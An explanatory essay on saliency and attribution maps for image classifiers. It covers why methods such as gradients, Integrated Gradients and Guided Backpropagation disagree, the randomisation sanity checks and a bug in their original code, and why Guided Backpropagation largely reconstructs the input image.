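# Saliency maps that ignore the model: when disagreement between attribution methods is error

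## Saliency maps and the two explanations of their disagreement

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each feature of an input by its importance to one prediction of a neural network. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores form a heatmap that might be bright over a bird's head and dark over the branch behind it. Engineers use these maps to check whether a classifier's prediction depends on the bird or on the branch. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing them, and two methods applied to the same network and image often give different maps.

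A disagreement between saliency maps has two possible explanations. Each map may be a correct answer to a different question, in which case the user has to decide which question matters. Or at least one of the maps is wrong, and the user should discard it.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and puts out one number per class. Between the two lie layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of m layers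 as

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

where x is the image, each W holds the weights of a layer, each b its biases, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. Many image networks contain convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights slide across the picture. Each grid produces a feature map, a coarse image of where its pattern occurs. The numbers that leave the last layer are the logits, raw scores for the classes before conversion to probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the highest logit usually belongs to the right label. The engineers choose the architecture beforehand, so whatever the network has learned from its data is in the weights and biases.

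Most of the methods below start from the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. The gradient gives a slope for each pixel, which is how fast the logit rises or falls when that pixel's value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the slope is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. One backward pass computes all the slopes. It starts at the logit and works back to the image, multiplying at each layer by the weights and by the slope of each ReLU, which is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative.

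### From gradients to maps

The gradient map is the list of slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the logit of the class in question and xᵢ is the value of feature i. The slopes are often shown as absolute values. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any feature. For images this is typically a black picture. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

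IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The resulting scores sum to exactly S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It computes ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and aₖ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass at the ReLUs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for distributing the logit backward through the layers.

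These methods can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, but Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives 1, the full increase in output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the zero a defect because the feature affected the output and an attribution method should reflect that. But the zero also correctly describes the function at x = 2, where a small change in x doesn't change the output.

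### A two-feature example

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ equals 8 at the point (1, 5). Its gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while gradient times input is (3, 5), which ranks x₂ first. Neither map is wrong, because they measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity, since adding one unit to x₁ raises the output by 3 and adding one unit to x₂ raises it by 1. Gradient times input measures contribution relative to zero, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5.

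Integrated Gradients sides with gradient times input here. The slopes of a linear function are the same everywhere, so their average along the line from (0, 0) is again (3, 1), and multiplying by the input gives (3, 5). (The discussion of linear models by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, has a stray factor of one half at this point. Completeness exposes the slip, since half of each score would add up to 4 instead of 8.)

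Now consider a third map, (|x₁|, |x₂|) = (1, 5). It, too, puts x₂ first, in agreement with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But the weights 3 and 1 do not enter into it. Suppose the second weight were zero, so that the function ignored x₂ altogether:

| Map at (1, 5) | f = 3x₁ + x₂ | f = 3x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 5) | (3, 0) |
| Absolute input | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

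After the change, the first two maps give x₂ a score of zero, but the third still ranks it highest. The third map agreed with gradient times input in the original case only because of the numbers chosen.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial version of the first two rows. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. An investor with new money should compare the slopes and choose the second investment. The products, $105,000 and $10,000, are the amounts each investment contributed to the final $115,000, so the first gets most of the credit. Ancona and colleagues call attribution by slopes local and attribution by products global, and treat them as different tasks.

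### The case for different questions

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted methods as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none of them minded differences in the raw scores, since 24 considered these incomparable between methods.

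Krishna and colleagues then measured how much the methods disagree. One of their datasets, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for high or low risk of reoffending. On this dataset, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is roughly the split between sensitivity and contribution in the two-feature example, and it is hard to explain if the methods simply err at random.

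A few months later, two of the same researchers and a colleague offered an explanation for the split. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all replace the model, in some neighbourhood of the input, with the linear function that fits it best, and report the coefficients. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the measure of fit. For the gradient map, the neighbourhood is the input plus vanishingly small random noise; for SmoothGrad, the noise has a fixed width. Integrated Gradients scales the input by random factors between 0 and 1, and gradient times input scales it by factors close to 1. Occlusion switches features off one at a time, while LIME and KernelSHAP switch off random subsets, with different weightings. C-LIME uses the same noise as SmoothGrad but fits the model's outputs instead of its slopes.

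If the model is curved, a linear function that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in another. Han and colleagues formalise this as a "no free lunch" theorem. For any explanation that is accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as great as the distance between the model and the nearest linear function. So it is futile to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

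For a linear model this distance is zero, so the theorem can't explain why the maps in the example above differed. They differed because the coefficients multiply different quantities. When a method adds noise, the coefficients multiply the features, and the fit returns the weights w. When it scales or switches features, they multiply the scaling factors, and the fit returns w times x. Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression of life expectancy on World Health Organization data. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP recovered the weights times the inputs. With a neural network on the same data, they disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, to see which method was best at finding unimportant ones. Each group did best under the kind of disturbance its own methods use,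 which was adding noise for the first group and setting features to zero for the second.

Ancona and colleagues found something similar on images when they compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion of single pixels on a network that recognises handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking, the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. They interpret this to mean that occlusion captures the effect of each pixel alone, while Integrated Gradients captures the effect of many pixels together.

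More recent work extends the argument to choices inside a single method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, (½, ½). With baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, (0, 1), because only that feature has changed. Both results are right for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share specifications such as the baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in features treated as missing and how they handle the joint effects of several features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites the view that different baselines can serve different scientific questions, and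 *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model.

All this makes a strong case for the methods it covers, but it does not mean that the questions they answer are equally good, and the two main sources disagree about that. Han and colleagues hold that an explanation of a linear model should return its weights. For continuous data, they recommend the gradient and its relatives, or a modified form of the other methods. Ancona and colleagues think that people usually want an explanation to give contributions. The dispute is about which question to ask, since both sides accept that (3, 1) and (3, 5) are true of the function.

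### The case for error

The third map, (1, 5), cannot be defended this way. It shows how large each feature is, which is not a property of the model. Any map is the correct answer to some question, so the first explanation defends a map only if that question is about the model. A map's target quantity is the property of the model that the map is claimed to report. For the gradient map, this is the slope of the logit, and for Integrated Gradients, it is a share of the change from the baseline. Once someone has named the target quantity, the map amounts to a claim that can be false. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean whether an explanation's claim about the model is correct.

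Krishna and colleagues also considered error as an explanation, suggesting that as models grow more complex, the methods may increasingly produce "differently false explanations". In their experiments, disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Their image results are harder to interpret than those on COMPAS. On an ImageNet classifier, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed to a similar degree. A correlation near zero could occur if both maps are correct answers to unrelated questions, or if one map is correct and the other is full of noise.

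Users can't reliably settle the disagreement by majority vote either. In the two-feature example, two of the three maps favour x₂, but one of those two contains no information about the function. In practice, many users have no sound way to choose. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements, in 86% of the responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as staying with a favourite method, or admitted they had none. Wang and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to check which scores are correct, because a network gives one output for an input with perhaps hundreds of thousands of features, and infinitely many sets of scores add up to that output.

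Visual plausibility is no safer a guide. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also failed their randomisation tests. Like (|x₁|, |x₂|), an edge detector's output depends only on the input, yet it will often trace the object that the classifier has named.

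Han and colleagues list Guided Backpropagation among the methods that do not fit their framework, so the framework cannot be used to defend it. That alone proves little, because Grad-CAM is on the same list. But anyone who defends Guided Backpropagation as an answer to a different question still has to say what that question is. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, but even they make an exception for a map largely insensitive to the model's parameters, which they say cannot by itself support strong claims about how that model reasons.

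## The parameter and label randomisation tests and their results

A map that contains no information about the model stays the same when the model changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues at Google Brain built two tests on this observation. In both, an experimenter compares a saliency method's maps for a normally trained network with its maps for a spoiled network of the same architecture. For the parameter test, the experimenter spoils the network by overwriting its weights with random numbers. For the label test, the experimenter trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels.

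### The parameter test

In the parameter randomisation test, the experimenter uses a saliency method to compute a map for an image from a trained network, re-initialises the network with random weights, and computes the map for the same image again. Everything the network had learned was in its old weights, so if the method's maps depend on what the network learned, the second map should differ substantially from the first.

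Suppose the random draw turns the weights 3 and 1 of the two-feature example into −2 and 0.5. At the point (1, 5), the three maps respond like this:

| Map at (1, 5) | Trained weights (3, 1) | Random weights (−2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (−2, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 5) | (−2, 2.5) |
| Absolute input | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

The absolute input fails the test because randomisation does not change it, while the gradient passes. Gradient times input is harder to judge. Both scores change and one switches sign, but x₂ still ranks first because its value is five times that of x₁. The same ambiguity occurs with real images.

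Re-initialising the whole network shows whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not which weights matter. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomised the weights layer by layer. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer that computes the logits and re-initialises one more layer at each step towards the image, while the layers above stay randomised. Independent randomisation re-initialises a single layer while the others keep their trained weights.

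Much of the argument depends on the first step of the cascade. In a bird classifier, this step randomises the weights that connect features to species. The network keeps what it has learned about beaks and feathers, but the logit for each species becomes a random mixture of those features, and the prediction is worthless. If a method still produces the same map, it has not used those weights.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four similarity scores. Two are Spearman correlations between the pixel rankings, one using signed pixel scores and the other their absolute values. The others are the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions in small patches of each map. To calibrate the scores, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and all four scores averaged within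 0.005 of zero. A score well above zero therefore means that two maps have something in common, which may come from the image rather than the network.

Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for failure. They also rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, which discards the overall size of the scores. This matters for Integrated Gradients because its scores add up to the change in the logit, and that total can be very different in a random network. They acknowledge the loss but argue that it does not affect how people perceive the maps.

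### The label test

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this by memorising the pictures, but it then does no better than guessing on new ones. They computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. If the maps agree, the method is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels. They give the example of a CT scan. If its explanation stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained anything about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

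The label test requires an extra training run, and its result is harder to interpret. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, one reviewer was not fully convinced by the test's logic. The features that help a network memorise a picture may be the same ones that help classify it. If one network recognises shoes by their outline and another has memorised a particular shoe by its outline, correct maps for both will mark the outline. The reviewer raised the paper's rating after the authors' reply but still thought it lacked a thorough discussion of the label test. The parameter test avoids this problem because random weights contain no memorised pictures.

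### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues explain both tests in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's maps the same. Every saliency method has some, but a method is unfit for a task if it is invariant to something the task depends on. Debugging a classifier depends on the weights, since they contain any mistake the classifier has learned. An engineer can't find that mistake with maps that would look the same without it. Someone who only wants the outlines of objects can use an edge detector, even though it is invariant to every change in the model.

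The verdict therefore always applies to a method on a particular task. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes a case where a failing method may do little harm. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, small local features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain. A map that reflects only the network's early layers, which detect such features, might be good enough for this task.

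Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and filled the map with the output would easily pass the parameter test, but the map would be useless. One of the NeurIPS reviewers made the general point that the tests can expose bad explanations but can't identify really good ones.

### Networks and data

The main experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional network whose top five predictions for an ImageNet photograph include the right label 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised its layers one block at a time, including the biases and the variables of batch normalisation (a step that standardises the signals between layers). The cascade from the logits to the image took 17 stages.

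They also used two kinds of small network, a network with two convolutional layers and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers. They trained these to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On the digits, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the perceptron 98.7%. They ran the label test only on these small networks, so the paper has no label-test results for photographs.

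A reviewer had asked how much the results depended on how the random weights were drawn. The published version reports that a truncated normal distribution and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

### Results of the parameter test

The gradient map passed. On Inception v3, its signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed too, but it did so less clearly, because its maps for the randomised network stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

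Those two were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map, pixel by pixel, by the Grad-CAM map to add fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse regions. In the conference proceedings, Adebayo and colleagues write that on all networks and datasets, the maps of both methods "show no change regardless of model degradation". When they randomised a single layer, the maps again stayed almost the same, whichever layer they chose.

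They also tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have told from them which network had been trained.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed or failed depending on the measure. In the main figure, the shape of the junco, a small songbird, remained visible in both maps after several blocks were randomised. Similarity was also strong by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the edge histograms, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero.

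### Results of the label test

The gradient map and SmoothGrad changed substantially when the labels were random. Grad-CAM's maps broke up into less connected regions. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still clear. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones. The effect is strongest for MNIST, where the background pixels are zero, so any product with the input is also zero there.

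In the label randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels, so the method did not fail outright. Adebayo and colleagues object that the map from the random-label network still looked plausible, with positive scores across most of the digit. This finding is weaker than the one from the parameter test because it shows that the map could mislead a person, whereas the parameter test was meant to show that the map doesn't depend on the model.

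The two findings are also hard to reconcile. The networks in the label test had the same architecture, were given the same images, and differed only in their weights. A method that ignored the weights entirely would have produced identical maps for both. The maps visibly changed, so the paper's own results are evidence that Guided Backpropagation depends on at least some of the weights.

### The bug in the original code

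Two years later, Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade and obtained Guided Backpropagation maps that differed from the published ones. They confirmed a bug in the original implementation. The bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the cascade reached the early layers, nearest the image.

Guided Grad-CAM is the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. Before publication, a reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the submitted figures broke this rule. In one picture, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a score of zero, but Guided Grad-CAM did not. Throughout the submission, the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked "pixel for pixel" the same as the Guided Backpropagation maps next to them. The reviewer considered the Guided Grad-CAM maps incorrect. The reviewer also separately pointed to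 an error in the description of Guided Backpropagation and asked whether the implementation was right.

The reviewer had found two methods giving the same picture for one network. The bug that Sixt and colleagues confirmed may have had a different cause, since it made a single method give the same picture for different networks. But the reviewer's rule about products also casts doubt on one of the published results. If Grad-CAM's map changes when the weights do, its product with an unchanged Guided Backpropagation map should change too, at least in which regions are bright. It is hard to see how Grad-CAM could pass the test while Guided Grad-CAM showed no change at all.

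Sixt and colleagues mention the bug in a footnote about the main cascade figure and don't discuss the other experiments. But the same doubt applies to every result for the two guided methods that involved randomising early layers, including the late stages of the cascade and the independent randomisation of the lower layers. It probably also applies to the X-ray example, since all of that network's weights were random. The results for the gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input don't depend on the faulty maps.

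### What survives the correction

Sixt and colleagues ran their own parameter test on VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They used 200 validation images and a different software library, so the original bug can't have affected their results. When they randomised only the last layer, the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical. Several other methods that alter the backward pass, including some rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, were also insensitive to later layers.

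VGG-16 computes its logits for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same features, and the two calculations differ only in the last layer's weights and biases. If these don't influence a saliency map, the map can't show why the network gave the cat a higher logit than the spaniel. Sixt and colleagues conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain the prediction.

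The original claim must therefore be narrowed. Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers but depends on the early ones, so its map can reflect which edges and textures the early layers respond to. Nie, Zhang and Patel, whose theoretical analysis Adebayo and colleagues cite in their 2018 paper, had already found that the method seems to partially recover the input image.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up also led by Adebayo, states the result more narrowly. It treats randomisation as a realistic accident, in which someone re-initialises a model's weights by mistake before using it. On VGG-16, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and related methods were "visually and quantitatively invariant to higher layer parameters". The related methods include DeconvNet, an older method that also discards negative signals during the backward pass, and PatternNet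 and Pattern Attribution, which try to separate signal from noise in each layer's input.

In the follow-up, human participants also judged whether a model was fit for use. They firmly rejected a model with a re-initialised top layer because its predicted labels were wrong, and rarely because of its maps. An insensitive map might therefore do little practical damage in this case, since the fault is obvious from the predictions. The danger is greater when a network predicts well for a bad reason, because the engineer then has to rely on the map to find the fault.

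### What the architecture contributes

In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues call some methods independent of the model. A reviewer had asked them to tone down such statements and refer to the model's parameters instead, because re-initialising the weights leaves the network's architecture in place. They accept the point in the discussion section. Earlier researchers had found that random networks provide useful features for classification, and that fitting one to a single image is enough to remove noise from the image or fill in missing parts. A map that ignores the weights might therefore still reveal something about the assumptions built into the architecture.

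Adebayo and colleagues show with a toy network how an architecture can produce outlines without any learning. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, each pixel lies under the filter at nine positions, so a small change in its brightness affects nine of the terms in the sum. Only the terms whose ReLU is switched on pass the change on to the output. The gradient of the output l at pixel x is therefore

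∂l/∂x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉

where each w is the filter weight that covers the pixel at one of the nine positions, and a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. Inside an area of uniform brightness, the nine ReLUs are either all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same score, which is the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the score is different. This is true of almost any filter, including a random one, and the edges appear in the map although the network has learned nothing.

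A reviewer objected that such a network is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges might explain it correctly. The objection holds for this example, where the map is the plain gradient. The gradient gives the true slopes by definition, and its values change whenever the filter does. Outlines in a map therefore don't prove that the map is wrong. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that its map stays the same when the later weights change.

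Adebayo and colleagues would accept a map that ignores the weights only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the bird or the branch needs more than that, because the same architecture could learn to use either. The paper says that methods that fail its tests cannot support tasks that require faithfulness to the model or the data, but it ends by describing the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". These statements are compatible if the first is about tasks and not about the methods as such.

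### How later researchers use the tests

The 2018 experiments tested a few methods on convolutional networks and small perceptrons, and later researchers have drawn different conclusions from them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat sensitivity to the weights as a minimum requirement, and the logic of invariances supports nothing stronger.

Ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation is a further step, and it conflicts with other evidence. Binder and colleagues (2023) report in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on such a ranking but clearly outperform several gradient-based methods in occlusion tests. These tests cover the features that a map ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. By that standard, methods that largely ignore the later layers were better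 at finding the pixels the network needed than some of the methods that passed the randomisation tests.

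## Why Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the image

Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient in one step of the backward pass, which explains why its pictures are clean and why they are insensitive to the last layers. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a simple random network the method returns approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about. In trained networks it returns a filtered version of the image, and the early layers do most of the filtering.

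### Three rules for the backward pass

The gradient, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation all send a signal from one neuron, such as a logit, back to the pixels. They differ only at the ReLUs. Let y be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up, and R the signal that arrives at it on the way down:

| Method | Passes R on if | y = 2, R = 3 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −2, R = 3 | y = −2, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
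| Gradient | y > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient's rule follows from calculus, since it multiplies R by the slope of the ReLU. A negative R means the neuron counts against the class, but DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard this evidence.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a given neuron. They ran the image through the network, set all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero, and worked back to the input. At each layer they undid the pooling, applied a ReLU and applied the filters in reverse. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so it has no exact inverse. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded the position of each maximum (the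 "switches") and sent the signal back there. They applied a ReLU on the way back because the network's own ReLUs keep its features from being negative, so a valid reconstruction of those features shouldn't be negative either. They expected the output to resemble a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. DeconvNet was thus designed to reconstruct part of the image, but it is doubtful whether the weighting reflects those contributions.

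A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that DeconvNet is equivalent or similar to computing a gradient. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined DeconvNet's rule with the gradient's to make Guided Backpropagation. They tested both methods on a network without max-pooling, which therefore had no switches. For its higher layers, DeconvNet gave no recognisable structure, while Guided Backpropagation gave sharp pictures. They blocked the negative signals because these belong to neurons that lower the activation they wanted to visualise. That is a sensible reason when showing what excites a neuron, but a poor one when explaining why a network preferred one class to another, since that also depends on the evidence against each class. Springenberg and colleagues also noted that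 neither DeconvNet nor Guided Backpropagation computes a true gradient.

### An example with two pixels

Take an image patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. A filter's response is the sum of its weights times the pixels, and the table gives what each pair of copies sends back to the patch:

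| Filter | Response | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The gradient cancels because each active filter appears in it once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Guided Backpropagation drops the copies with the minus sign. It also drops the filters that did not respond, which makes the map depend on the image. The filters that responded all have a positive first entry. Their first entries add up to 2 and their second entries, 1 and −1, cancel, so the sum points in the same direction as the patch. DeconvNet keeps all four filters, including those that did not respond, and these add up to zero.

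Because the copies also cancel on the forward pass, this network outputs 0 for every patch. Neither pixel has any effect, so the gradient map (0, 0) is correct. But Guided Backpropagation gives the first pixel a score of 2, and for the patch (0, 1) it would give the second pixel the same score. These scores are wrong as measures of sensitivity and also of contribution, since replacing either pixel with zero doesn't change the output.

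### The image-recovery theorem

Nie and colleagues replace the hand-picked weights with random ones. Their three-layer network has an input layer, a convolutional layer with N filters followed by ReLUs, and a layer that computes the logits. All the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. They prove that if N is large enough, the Guided Backpropagation map for any logit is approximately proportional to the image x.

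The proof follows the same steps as the example. Setting the negative output weights to zero leaves an average of c/√(2π). Among the filters, only those with a positive response to the patch y remain. Their components at right angles to y point either way equally often and average out, but their components along y are all positive. If the blocked filters count as zero, the average filter is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. Multiplying the two averages gives the average contribution of one filter at one position:

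(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖

The gradient keeps the signs of the output weights, which average to zero, so no systematic pattern remains in its map. A second theorem shows that this map looks like random noise, as does DeconvNet's map in a network without pooling. Noise is the correct result for the gradient, because the slopes of a random function are random.

The formula contains y/‖y‖ rather than y, so it keeps the direction of each patch but scales it to a standard length. The map is the sum of these scaled patches, each put back in its place. To equate this sum with the image, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length. Real photographs don't satisfy this, because a patch of bright sky is a much longer vector than a patch of shadow. The term "image recovery" therefore slightly overstates the result, since the method evens out the brightness of different regions.

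In the acknowledgements, they thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of the theorem. Sixt later helped to uncover the bug in the 2018 randomisation code. The published appendix still has a slip. It treats each blocked filter as a random vector at right angles to the patch, when the rule replaces it with zero. Both average to zero, so the result for Guided Backpropagation still holds.

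### Filter size, filter count and pooling

The theorem needs many filters because it relies on averages. With the four filters above, the patch (2, 1) also gives (2, 0), which points about 27 degrees away from the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that the required number of filters is proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the tolerated error. For a 3-by-3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 weights, and an error of 0.1, they estimate that on the order of a thousand filters at most are needed.

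Convolutional networks meet this condition fairly easily because their filters are small. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes the whole image as input, so for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels p is 150,528. Nie and colleagues tested both cases with random weights and a picture of a tabby cat. A convolutional layer with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels was enough for Guided Backpropagation to produce a recognisable cat, while a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons produced only noise. They then shrank the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and gave the fully connected layer 70,000 neurons. The result was still worse than that of a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

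Max-pooling makes little difference to Guided Backpropagation or the gradient, but it lets DeconvNet reconstruct the image. The pooling switches send each signal back to the position in its window where the filter responded most strongly. That response is usually positive, so the switches have roughly the same effect as the forward ReLU condition that DeconvNet lacks. In the two-pixel example, pooling would tend to remove (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), because their response to this patch is zero after the ReLU and a neighbouring patch would probably produce a larger one. That leaves (2, 0), as with Guided Backpropagation. The match is imperfect because some windows contain no positive response, while others contain several but keep only the largest. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is why DeconvNet's pictures have an odd texture. When they added a pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet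 produced a recognisable cat instead of noise.

The argument also extends to deep networks. If all the layers above the first are random and wide, the signal reaching the first layer's ReLUs again behaves approximately like independent draws with mean zero, so depth hardly matters. In a VGG-16 with random weights, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

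### Where the outlines come from

Guided Backpropagation's maps usually look more like a line drawing than a photograph. There are at least two reasons for this, and a third mechanism produces outlines in the plain gradient as well. A long row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 3 is enough to compare them. The table gives the scores of the three pixels on either side of the jump:

| | Dark | Dark | Dark | Bright | Bright | Bright |
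|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided Backpropagation, many random filters | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 2.17 | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation, edge filters only | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, sum-pooling network | 1 | −3 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The second row comes from applying Nie and colleagues' formula to three-pixel patches, without the constant factor. Far from the jump, dark and bright pixels both score 1.73 because the formula scales every patch to the same length. Near the jump, patches contain both dark and bright pixels, so the scores dip on the dark side and peak on the bright side. An untrained network with random weights can therefore emphasise edges.

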